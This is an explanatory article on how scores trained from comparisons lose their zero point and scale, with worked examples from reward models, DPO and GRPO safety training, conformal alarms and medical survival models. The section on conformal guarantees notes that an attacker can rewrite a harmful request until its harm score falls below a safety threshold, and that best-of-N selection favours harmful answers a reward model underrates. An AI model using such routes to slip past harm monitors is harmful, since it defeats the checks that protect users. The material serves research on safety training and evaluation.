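In the experiment, the system wrote 16 reviews and accepted the best if it scored above 0.599. Otherwise it wrote 16 more and required a score above 0.748.

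| Method, up to 32 reviews | Bad reviews accepted | Good reviews accepted | Good reviews rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 210 | 1,539 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 225 | 1,510 | 73 |
| Two batches of 16, raised thresholds | 63 | 1,053 | 548 |

The raised thresholds cut bad acceptances by 70%. They also reduced the share of good reviews the system accepted from 95.4% to 65.7%, so it rejected about three more good reviews for every bad acceptance it avoided. The middle row shows that working in batches took 22% less time but did not prevent failures by itself. Best-of-32 sampling with a single higher threshold might have done just as well.

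These results come from favourable conditions, because the annotators were simulated and their choices contained exactly the kind of noise that the model assumes. The raised thresholds also come entirely from the reward model's scores, without any check against true quality. If the reward model consistently overrates one kind of bad answer, answers of that kind can still pass.

### Ranking first and calibrating afterwards

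A developer can also leave the comparisons as they are and use a separate set of numerical labels to convert the finished scores to the labels' scale. The usual method is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function of the score with the smallest squared error on the labels. The algorithm sorts the cases by score, finds neighbours whose labels are in the wrong order, and replaces both labels with their average. It repeats this until no value is lower than the one before it.

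| Score | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harm | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| After averaging 4 and 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| After including the 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

A new case with a score of 2.2 now has an estimated harm of 3. If a system should act at a harm of 5, its threshold is a score of about 2.87, found by drawing a straight line between the values at 2.6 and 3.0. If the labels are 0 for safe and 1 for dangerous, the same procedure estimates the probability that a case is dangerous.

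CAIRO, the two-stage method by Vanhems and colleagues, restores the scale in this way after training on order. They prove that, with unlimited data, isotonic regression recovers the true average outcome of every case if the first stage has ordered all cases by those averages. With limited data, the predictions for the cases used in the calibration are still right on average within each group of merged cases, because each group receives the average of its labels. This holds even if the ranking is useless. If the scores run exactly opposite to the labels, the algorithm merges all the cases into one group and predicts the overall average for each.

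CAIRO's implementation also gives any score above the highest one in the calibration set the same value as that highest score. In the small table above, an accident far worse than any labelled case would still have an estimated harm of 8.

Vanhems and colleagues tested the method on five public data sets. The table gives the typical prediction error for each. The CAIRO figures come from whichever of its three versions did best on each data set, which slightly biases the comparison in CAIRO's favor.

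| Data | Cases | CAIRO | Same network, squared error | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy of cars | 392 | 3.19 | 12.32 | 2.99 |
| Crime rates | 1,994 | 0.142 | 0.190 | 0.138 |
| Computer hardware | 209 | 73.7 | 334.0 | 87.8 |
| Concrete slump | 103 | 3.52 | 23.39 | 4.45 |
| Age of abalones | 4,177 | 2.12 | 3.26 | 2.17 |

CAIRO beat the network trained on squared error by a wide margin, but that network's predictions of cars' fuel economy had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the true values. Fuel economy is easy to predict from a car's weight and engine, so the training had probably failed for some reason other than the choice of loss. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, is a fairer comparison. CAIRO was better on three data sets and worse on two, mostly by small amounts, so restoring the scale afterwards doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. However,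 CAIRO doesn't reduce the need for numerical labels, because it uses them in both stages.

#### How far a few labels go

Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, study the case in which a ranking model already exists and the developer has a small new sample with yes-or-no labels. They bound the error of the probabilities that isotonic regression produces. Let $p$ be the share of dangerous cases, $n$ the number of new labels, and $r$ the ranking regret, which is how much more often the model misorders a dangerous and a safe case than the best possible model would. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared difference between the calibrated and the true probabilities is at most

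$$\sqrt{8p(1-p)\,r}+96\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n}}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8/\delta)}{n}}$$

The bound goes to zero as the ranking approaches the best possible one and the number of labels grows. It is too loose for a developer to use in deciding how many labels to collect, since the middle term falls below 0.1 only with more than 30 million labels. It is also weak when danger is rare. With $p=0.01$ and $r=0.01$, the first term alone is 0.028, whereas predicting 1% for every case gives an error of at most 0.0099.

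Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained a ranking model on a third of a collection of 4,601 emails, some of them spam, and set that training data aside. Calibrating this model on small samples from the second third, starting at about 150 emails, gave more accurate spam probabilities than training a new model from scratch. With larger samples, the ranking model's mistakes limited the accuracy of the calibrated probabilities, and a new model did better. A data set of internet advertisements showed the same pattern.

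Rare dangers, like rare collisions, take more labelled cases to measure. If about 1% of cases near the intended threshold are dangerous, estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,500 labelled cases from that range.

Isotonic regression can't correct wrong context offsets, even with more labels, because it fits one curve to all cases. Suppose a score of 3 means a 10% chance of collision in one drive and a 0.1% chance in another. If both drives are equally common in the calibration data, the calibrated value is about 5%, which is correct on average but too low for the first drive and too high for the second. The developer has to fix the offsets first, by adding labels or reference cases within each context or by collecting comparisons between contexts.

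### Restoring the scale during training

Search advertising needs both a good order and a meaningful scale. The system ranks the advertisements for a query, and the price that an advertiser pays depends on the predicted probability of a click. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, describe how Google combined the two by training on a weighted sum

$$\alpha L_{\text{rank}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{log}}$$

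The first term, the ranking loss, compares the advertisements for one query with each other. The second is the ordinary logistic loss for predicting whether a user clicks.

A ranking loss alone doesn't set the overall level of the scores, so they can drift up or down together during training. Eventually they can become so large that the computer no longer represents the differences between them accurately, and later calibration can't fix this. Scores in Google's advertising models have a long time to drift because the models train continuously on new data.

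Yan and colleagues trained several versions on five months of data and compared them with the model then in use, which was trained with only the logistic loss.

| Training | Average predicted click probability | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss alone | −99.6% | −1.8% |
| Ranking loss, calibrated afterwards | 0.0% | −1.8% |
| Ranking and logistic loss together | 0.0% | +0.9% |

Calibrating the scores afterwards with a fitted logistic curve restored the average click probability, but it could not restore the order that the model had lost as it drifted. The combined loss solved both problems, and Google put it into use in a system where even a 0.5% improvement in ranking quality has a large commercial effect.

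When the data set is fixed and training eventually stops, calibrating after training works much better. The next table shows results for Istella, a public collection of search results, on which the models also had to predict whether each page was relevant. Ranking quality is highest when the relevant pages come first, and a lower logistic loss means more accurate probabilities.

| Training | Ranking quality | Logistic loss |
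|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss alone | 0.638 | 0.0600 |
| Ranking loss alone | 0.698 | 2.5206 |
| Ranking loss, calibrated afterwards | 0.698 | 0.0651 |
| Ranking and logistic loss together | 0.686 | 0.0618 |
| Ranking loss with a virtual item | 0.698 | 0.0645 |

The virtual item in the last row is an extra search result with a fixed score of zero, which the ranking loss compares with the real results. Yan and colleagues show that, for a pairwise loss, adding this item is the same as adding a logistic loss for each real result, so it is the same technique as the boundary answer in *Safe RLHF*, which appeared a year later. On a second public collection, the virtual item gave slightly less accurate probabilities than calibrating afterwards.

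Joint training suits a system that keeps learning and receives absolute labels as a by-product, as advertising systems do with clicks. A safety team that pays experts for each label would usually do better to finish training on comparisons and then use the labels for calibration.

### A threshold from dangerous cases alone

If a system only needs an alarm that catches most dangerous cases, it doesn't need probabilities. A method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, sets the alarm's threshold using only the order of the scores and a sample of cases known to be dangerous.

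Suppose a developer has 99 dangerous traffic scenes that played no part in training the score. The developer sorts them by score and sets the alarm to sound at the fifth-lowest score and everything above it. The system misses a new dangerous scene only if it scores below that value. If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It lands below the fifth-lowest old scene in at most five of those places, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. In general, with $n$ dangerous cases and an alarm from the $k$-th lowest score upwards,

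$$P(\text{miss})\le\frac{k}{n+1}$$

If the scores and the alarm threshold undergo the same strictly increasing transformation, the alarms stay the same. The score can therefore come from noiseless comparisons, even though it then has no meaningful zero or unit.

Because $k$ must be at least 1, a small sample limits how low a miss rate can be guaranteed. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 dangerous cases, and guaranteeing 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer than 999, the only rule that guarantees 0.1% is to sound the alarm every time. It would be hard to find 999 recorded road collisions, but a chatbot company could collect that many harmful answers.

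The 5% is an average over all the samples of 99 scenes that the developer might have drawn. The true miss rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and it exceeds 5% in about 44% of samples. A developer who wants to be more certain can lower the threshold to the second-lowest score, which keeps the true miss rate at or below 5% in about 96% of samples.

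#### What the guarantee assumes

The argument requires the old and new dangerous cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. Moving the system to another city or replacing a sensor can break this assumption. An attacker can also break it by rewriting a harmful request until it scores below the threshold. Best-of-$N$ sampling breaks it too, because choosing the answer with the lowest harm score favours harmful answers that the model scores too low. A developer who uses best-of-$N$ sampling should therefore apply the same selection when collecting the dangerous cases.

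The new threshold will be too high if reviewers examine only the answers that an earlier filter flagged, because that sample lacks the harmful answers with low scores. The true miss rate will then exceed the promised one. Randomly checking answers that passed the filter would correct this, but reviewers would find few harmful answers per hour.

Frames from the same drive resemble each other, so 99 frames from three near-crashes are not 99 independent cases. The developer should count each event once, using the highest score it reached while there was still time to warn the driver.

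#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. It holds even if the scores are random, but the alarm would then sound in about 95% of safe scenes. A poor ranking therefore causes unnecessary alarms instead of missed dangers, as long as the threshold comes from a representative sample. Developers can easily measure the false alarm rate on ordinary driving, because almost all of it is safe. The conformal method doesn't help them decide whether that rate is tolerable, because it gives no probability to weigh against the consequences.

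All misses count equally, so the 5% could include the worst accidents. The misses could also be concentrated in one kind of situation. If a tenth of dangerous scenes happen at night, a system that misses half of those and none in daylight still has an overall miss rate of 5%. Context offsets can cause this, for example if the model gives lower scores to all night scenes. Setting separate thresholds for day and night gives a guarantee for each, but the developer needs enough dangerous scenes from both.

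## Training a language model on relative preferences alone

A developer who uses comparisons to train a separate scoring model can restore the zero point of its scores afterwards. A developer can also use comparisons to train the language model that writes the answers, but then there is no separate score to correct. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so if training makes both answers in a pair less likely, other answers that nobody compared become more likely.

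### Direct preference optimisation

In the older method, developers train a reward model on comparisons, then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the version they started from. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, set out how to merge the two steps. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best language model under this objective is

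$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\bigl[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is a context offset, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this expression into the pairwise loss and trains the language model directly. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

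$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

It depends only on how much the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one. The table shows two ways to achieve the same relative gain, with $\beta=0.1$.

| | Before training | Intended result | Another result with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
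| Preferred answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Rejected answer | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| All other answers | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.9895 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

In both results, the preferred answer is 20 times as likely as the rejected one, up from twice as likely. But in the last column, the model has almost stopped giving the preferred answer, and the loss does not control what it writes instead.

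The penalty for moving away from the reference model may not prevent this, because Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the answers in the data. Under that narrower penalty, the best model cuts the probability of every answer in the data to at most 37% ($1/e$) of its starting value if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. Such an answer nearly always exists, since the data usually contain only two answers to each prompt.

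### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers. To find out whether it can be dangerous, they used DPO to train two small chatbots, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each chatbot wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and when both answers had the same label, a general reward model decided which was better.

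The loss fell as intended, but the chatbots also refused fewer requests. The refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama on the training requests, and by similar amounts on new ones.

The chatbots already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. A simplified example shows how training on such a pair can make a model more likely to agree. A language model gives each possible next word a score, which is the dot product of a vector for that word and a vector for the text so far. Suppose the word vectors are $(-2,1)$ for "No", $(-3,0)$ for "Never" and $(2,1)$ for "Yes", with the first coordinate running from refusing to agreeing. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training moves the text's vector along the difference between their vectors, $(1,1)$. Most of the refusal they share cancels out in the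 subtraction, and the remainder points towards agreeing. A step of $(0.5,0.5)$ changes the scores by −0.5 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and +1.5 for "Yes". If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they become 0.41, 0.08 and 0.51.

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

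For longer answers, they derived a measure of similarity from the model's internal vectors. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the rejected answer, the measure is

$$H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Training on pairs with high values lowered the probability of the preferred answers, and training on pairs with low values raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, which had been suggested earlier as a predictor, had almost no predictive power.

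In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted values. The refusal rate then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the rate fell again. Pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low values, so a developer might get much of the benefit by keeping only those pairs.

### Later findings and repairs

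Later work has confirmed the displacement in other settings. *ACPO* (2026) tracked it in models that process both images and text, where the preferred answer's probability rose briefly and then declined steadily. Pipano and colleagues found that it persists over long training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts over four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that had become less likely after the first pass, 99.63% became less likely again in each later pass.

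One fix is to add an absolute term, $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, which penalises a low probability of the preferred answer. In the table's example, that probability falls from 0.10 to 0.01, which raises $-\log\pi$ by 2.30 but lowers the DPO loss by only 0.11. With any weight $\alpha$ above about 0.05, the change therefore increases the total loss. Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering the pairs increased refusals more.

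ACPO instead limits the training asymmetrically, so that it mostly changes the rejected answer and keeps the preferred one fairly steady. Pipano and colleagues' loss, *SquaredPO*, changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The effective $\beta$ for an answer grows as its probability falls, so an answer at a tenth of its original probability has ten times the original $\beta$. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's.

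| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but hardly improved on the original model. The preferred summaries still became less likely, though by a smaller amount. The new loss doesn't rule out displacement, since the fall to 0.01 and 0.0005 in the earlier example would lower this loss too. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary for avoiding displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

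None of these newer losses has an established record on refusals, and researchers still treat the problem as open. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) counts a small change to the model as favourable if it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. This is stricter than requiring only a wider gap between the two likelihoods.

### Pairs with two unsafe answers

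A comparison can also be correct when the preferred answer is harmful. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, annotators labelled each answer's safety separately from the comparison, so the less harmful answer in a pair may still be unsafe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from this data set and found that 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. Because the preferred answer is meant to be the safer one, both answers must be unsafe in roughly four in five pairs.

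This figure depends on one judge model and its definition of harm, but the data set's own labels also suggest that pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer are scarce. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used a version with more than 300,000 pairs, of which 51,166, or about 17%, were mixed. The rest had either two safe answers or two unsafe ones.

Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in such pairs as effectively inverted. The order may still be right, and the mistake is to treat an answer as safe because it is safer than the other one.

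Suppose someone asks how to make a poison, and a vague recipe is preferred to a detailed one. DPO makes the vague recipe more likely relative to the detailed one, which is an improvement if the model must give one of the two. But the pair contains no refusal, so the loss doesn't depend on how common refusals are. If displacement made both recipes less likely, it could help by shifting the lost probability to refusals. But when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates dropped about as much as they did with the full data. However, a general reward model had ranked those answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the preferred answer is the less harmful one.

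The absolute likelihood term makes the effect of training on these pairs worse, because it directly raises the probability of the vague recipe. The term is only appropriate when the preferred answer is acceptable, which a comparison cannot establish.

Several methods use safety labels to change the data. In *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the developer swaps the order if only the preferred answer is unsafe and, according to *Suan* (2026), discards pairs in which both are unsafe. *BSO* (2026) describes an additional margin that requires a wider gap between the answers when one is safe and the other unsafe. The loss still depends only on the gap, so displacement remains possible, but a safe and an unsafe answer are less similar than two refusals. Kim and colleagues report nearly perfect safety but a more conservative model. The method also discards most of the data if both answers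 are unsafe in four out of five pairs.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, keep all the pairs but reorder the answers within them. They score each answer by its helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times its harm, using a cost model like that of *Safe RLHF*, and run DPO on the new order. They raise $\lambda$ if the trained model's average harm score exceeds a limit, so the method still uses absolute information. A harm score above zero means an answer is unsafe. Ordinary DPO on helpfulness raised the average from 10.63 to 12.45. With $\lambda=0.4$ the average was −0.58, which met the limit of zero. But the standard deviation was 16.70, so if the scores were normally distributed, about 49% of the answers would still be unsafe.

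The simplest solution is to build better pairs. For its language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia paired safe answers to harmful requests with unsafe ones, and helpful answers to harmless requests with unnecessary refusals. It generated the answers with five models and filtered out those that didn't fit. The preferred answer in such data is acceptable by construction, so developers can safely add an absolute likelihood term. The model also learns from these pairs when not to refuse.

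### Rewards relative to a group

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. The advantage of answer $i$, which determines how training changes its probability, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

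Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The scores can be absolute, but subtracting their mean removes their common level, and dividing by their standard deviation removes their unit. With two answers, only their order is left, so the signal reduces to a pairwise preference, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows.

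Suppose four answers to the question about poison have harms of 9, 9, 8 and 6, and the reward is minus the harm. The mean reward is −8, and the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. Training therefore makes the last answer more likely, although its harm is 6. If the harms were 3, 3, 2 and 0, the advantages would be the same, but making the last answer more likely would be appropriate.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, identify this problem in mathematics and programming, where a wrong solution has a positive advantage if the others are worse. They replace the group mean with

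$$\max(R_{\min},\ \text{mean}(r))$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable reward. In the poison example with $R_{\min}=-1$, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages become −8, −8, −7 and −5. Once the group's average is acceptable, the answers compete with each other as before. Models that Garg and colleagues trained on programming this way did better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and vice versa.

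A yes-or-no safety reward also prevents the problem, because an unsafe answer scores 0 and can never exceed the group's mean. But if all the answers are unsafe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. If a fraction $p$ of the model's answers to a prompt are safe, a group of $G$ independent answers contains both kinds with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If each answer has probability $p$ of being safe, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one safe answer when $p=0.05$ and an 8% chance when $p=0.01$. The prompts on which the model most needs to improve therefore provide the least information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* that half of the groups in their preliminary experiment were entirely unsafe. Unsafe answers to difficult prompts also became more varied, which they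 attribute to a common extra term that encourages variety. When the advantages are zero, no safety signal steers that variety towards safe answers.

For each harmful prompt, their remedy, *Beacon*, adds a term for the absolute likelihood of a known safe answer. It also drops answers with weak signals and uses separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives the average error over three tests for harmful answers and one for unnecessary refusals. The supervised method, *ThinkSafe*, trains the model to imitate safe answers without group scores, and Beacon takes its safe answers from the same data.

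| Model | Before | GRPO | Supervised | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 6.3% |

Beacon was the safest on all four models, but the safe answers explain only part of its advantage over GRPO. On Qwen3-8B, Beacon still had an error of only 4.7% without the safe answers. Imitating safe answers alone also led to large improvements on the two Qwen models, while GRPO did better than imitation on the two DeepSeek models.

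These experiments mostly concern missing signals. There is little direct evidence that relative rewards reinforce the least harmful of several harmful answers. Chen and colleagues state that this can happen when rewards are graded but don't report how often, and Garg and colleagues tested no safety tasks. A developer could measure it with little effort by logging the share of unsafe answers with a positive advantage, then checking whether such answers become more common.

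### What relative rewards do well

Relative rewards remain popular because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its answers to one prompt and 90% of its answers to another. If training compared every answer with the overall average of 50%, a success would count for +0.5 on either prompt. Compared with the average for its own prompt, a success counts for +0.9 on the hard prompt and +0.1 on the easy one, so training gives more weight to unusual successes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the usual alternative, a second network that estimates each prompt's difficulty, can misjudge it. Subtracting the prompt's average also removes any error that a reward model trained on comparisons adds equally to every answer to that prompt.

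*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that GRPO corrects imperfectly for difficulty, undervaluing successes on very hard prompts and overvaluing them on very easy ones. If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are safe, a safe answer should have an advantage of about 9.9 true standard deviations. GRPO gives it 2.6 when it is the only safe answer in a group of eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 produce about the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. In its experiment, subtracting the mean without dividing made training improve faster and reach higher rewards.

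Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, replace the scores in each group of answers with evenly spaced ranks from 0 to 1, because the range of a reward model's scores can be unstable. This improved a model's writing in most of the areas they tested. On mathematics and logic, where a program can check the answers, using ranks alone did slightly worse than rewarding correctness with a small adjustment for rank. Niu and colleagues also cap the advantage of incorrect answers, however well they rank. A safety team could apply the same cap to unsafe answers, but it would need a safety label or a score with the same zero point for every prompt, and comparing answers to the same prompt provides neither.

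## Testing a ranked score before relying on it

Developers usually test a ranking model by checking how well it ranks. This test is enough for a system that only picks the best option in one context, but it cannot detect a wrong zero point or unit, the faults that training on comparisons is most likely to leave.

Pairwise accuracy, the area under the ROC curve and the concordance index depend only on which score in a pair is higher, so no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change them. The area under the ROC curve is the share of dangerous–safe pairs in the right order. The concordance index applies the same idea to data about when something happens, such as a death or a machine failure. It takes the pairs in which the data show which case had its event first, and measures how often that case had the higher risk score.

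Here are five traffic scenes with a model's predicted collision risks, and the same predictions doubled.

| Scene | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 2% | 6% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| Doubled | 4% | 12% | 16% | 30% | 80% |

If only scene D ends in a collision, the ROC area is 0.75 for both rows, because D scores above three of the four safe scenes in each. But a system that warns when the score is above 10% gives two warnings with the first row and four with the second.

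The Brier score can detect the difference because it uses the predicted values. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a collision and 0 for none, so lower is better. Doubling the predictions raises it from 0.18 to 0.23. Five scenes are far too few to rely on, though, because if the collision had happened in E instead of D, doubling would have lowered the Brier score from 0.08 to 0.03.

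### Two heart-risk models

British doctors use models of ten-year cardiovascular risk to decide which patients to treat. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two such models on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham and QRISK2 ranked patients almost equally well, with ROC areas of 0.776 and 0.771. But at the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, NICE Framingham selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while QRISK2 selected 110.

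QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so many of the men it selected had a true risk below 20%. A health service that chose NICE Framingham for its larger ROC area would have treated nearly twice as many men as one using QRISK2. NICE Framingham's ranking was still usable, and with a higher threshold it would probably have selected about as many men as QRISK2, with similar accuracy.

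### Survival models trained partly to rank

Survival models predict when an event will happen. DeepHit, a neural network from 2018, trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha L_{\text{likelihood}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{rank}}$$

The first term rewards accurate probabilities. The second penalises the model when it predicts a lower risk for someone who had the event than for someone who was still event-free at that time.

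*Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (2019) compared how well DeepHit and six other methods predicted when customers would leave a music-streaming service. The table shows four of the seven methods.

| Method | Concordance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHit | 0.888 | 0.147 |
| Random survival forest | 0.870 | 0.111 |
| Cox-Time | 0.861 | 0.107 |
| Linear Cox model | 0.816 | 0.127 |

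Of the seven methods, DeepHit ranked customers best but had the worst Brier score. Even the linear model, which ranked them worst, had a better Brier score. The researchers had used concordance to choose $\alpha = 0.001$, so they had trained DeepHit almost entirely on order.

For most methods, concordance is a better guide than this result suggests. In *Beyond Cox Models*, Rossi, Sartori and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on six data sets and found that good concordance usually came with a good Brier score (correlation 0.87). DeepHit was the only systematic exception, with the worst Brier score on five of the six data sets.

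The ranking term is only part of the explanation. According to *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024), DeepHit also assumes that everyone has the event by the end of the study period, so it overestimates the risk of people who would survive longer.

Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026), in *The Loss or the Architecture?*, separated the causes by training four networks with three losses on 20 data sets. When they tuned DeepHit's loss for concordance instead of the Brier score, the typical weight on ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Concordance improved by only 0.0018, while the Brier score got worse by 0.0117. But the likelihood loss without a ranking term did no better on the Brier score than DeepHit's loss tuned for that score. A third loss, which models the cumulative probability of the event directly, beat both on every data set. Much of DeepHit's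 disadvantage therefore seems to come from its likelihood term.

A pure ranking loss can produce good probabilities if a later step supplies the scale. In *Value-Monotonicity Matters*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) trained networks on order alone, then used the recorded event times to turn the scores into survival probabilities. On ten clinical data sets, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.131, compared with 0.130 for a Cox model and 0.160 for DeepHit. When they added a likelihood term to the ranking loss, the Brier score rose to 0.274. Developers therefore can't tell from the loss whether a finished score is calibrated, and have to measure it.

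They also have to measure it again after any recalibration. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) ran 290 calibration tests on cancer survival models, and the models failed 166 of them. Fitting a logistic curve to the finished scores restored much of the calibration without changing the ranking. But some corrections work better than others. In *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026), DeepHit failed every calibration test on data from a large cancer registry. After one correction, it passed 80% of one kind of test and all of another kind, but after a different correction it still failed every test.

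#### The case against relying on concordance

Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Chasing the C-index*, reviewed 92 papers on survival analysis and judged that about 72% used measures that didn't fit their aims. That figure also includes papers that failed to justify their assumptions about people who left a study early, so it doesn't show how many relied on concordance alone. Lillelund and colleagues point out that a model could predict every event at twice its true time and still have a high concordance index. They accept concordance when the aim is to rank, for example to decide which patients should get a scarce treatment first.

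In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) reproduced a published model of hard-drive failure with a concordance index of 0.96. The model still underestimated the risk of failure at all three time points they checked.

| Time | Predicted failures | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 24 months | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 36 months | 12.4% | 14.6% |

These figures come from the data used to fit the model, so the errors could well be larger on new drives. The concordance is also high partly because the original researchers included all the failed drives but only healthy drives more than seven years old, which makes the two groups easy to tell apart by age. Without the measurements of age and use, concordance fell to 0.87.

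### A safety model tested on both order and calibration

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that reads a written safety policy and a conversation, then estimates the probability that the chatbot's last answer is safe under that policy. A company can then change its rules without retraining the model.

The training data combine safe-or-unsafe labels with extra rules and severity pairs. Each extra rule is written for a particular conversation, and some make a previously safe answer unsafe. Each severity pair shows the same answer under a stricter and a more lenient version of one rule, so that the model learns to give the answer a lower safety score under the stricter version.

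The next table compares versions of the model with Llama Guard 3, an existing safety classifier. The first two columns of figures come from BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled chatbot answers, and the last comes from severity pairs built from the same collection.

| Model | Precision–recall area | Calibration error | Severity pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.965 | 0.017 | 78.2% |
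| Without extra rules | 0.980 | 0.049 | 76.2% |
| Without extra rules or severity pairs | 0.977 | 0.056 | 58.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.916 | 0.119 | 65.1% |

The area under the precision–recall curve is larger when the scores separate unsafe answers from safe ones better. On a given test set, it depends only on the order of the scores, although Jiang and colleagues list it as a calibration measure. The version without extra rules has the largest area of the four, but its calibration error is almost three times that of the full model.

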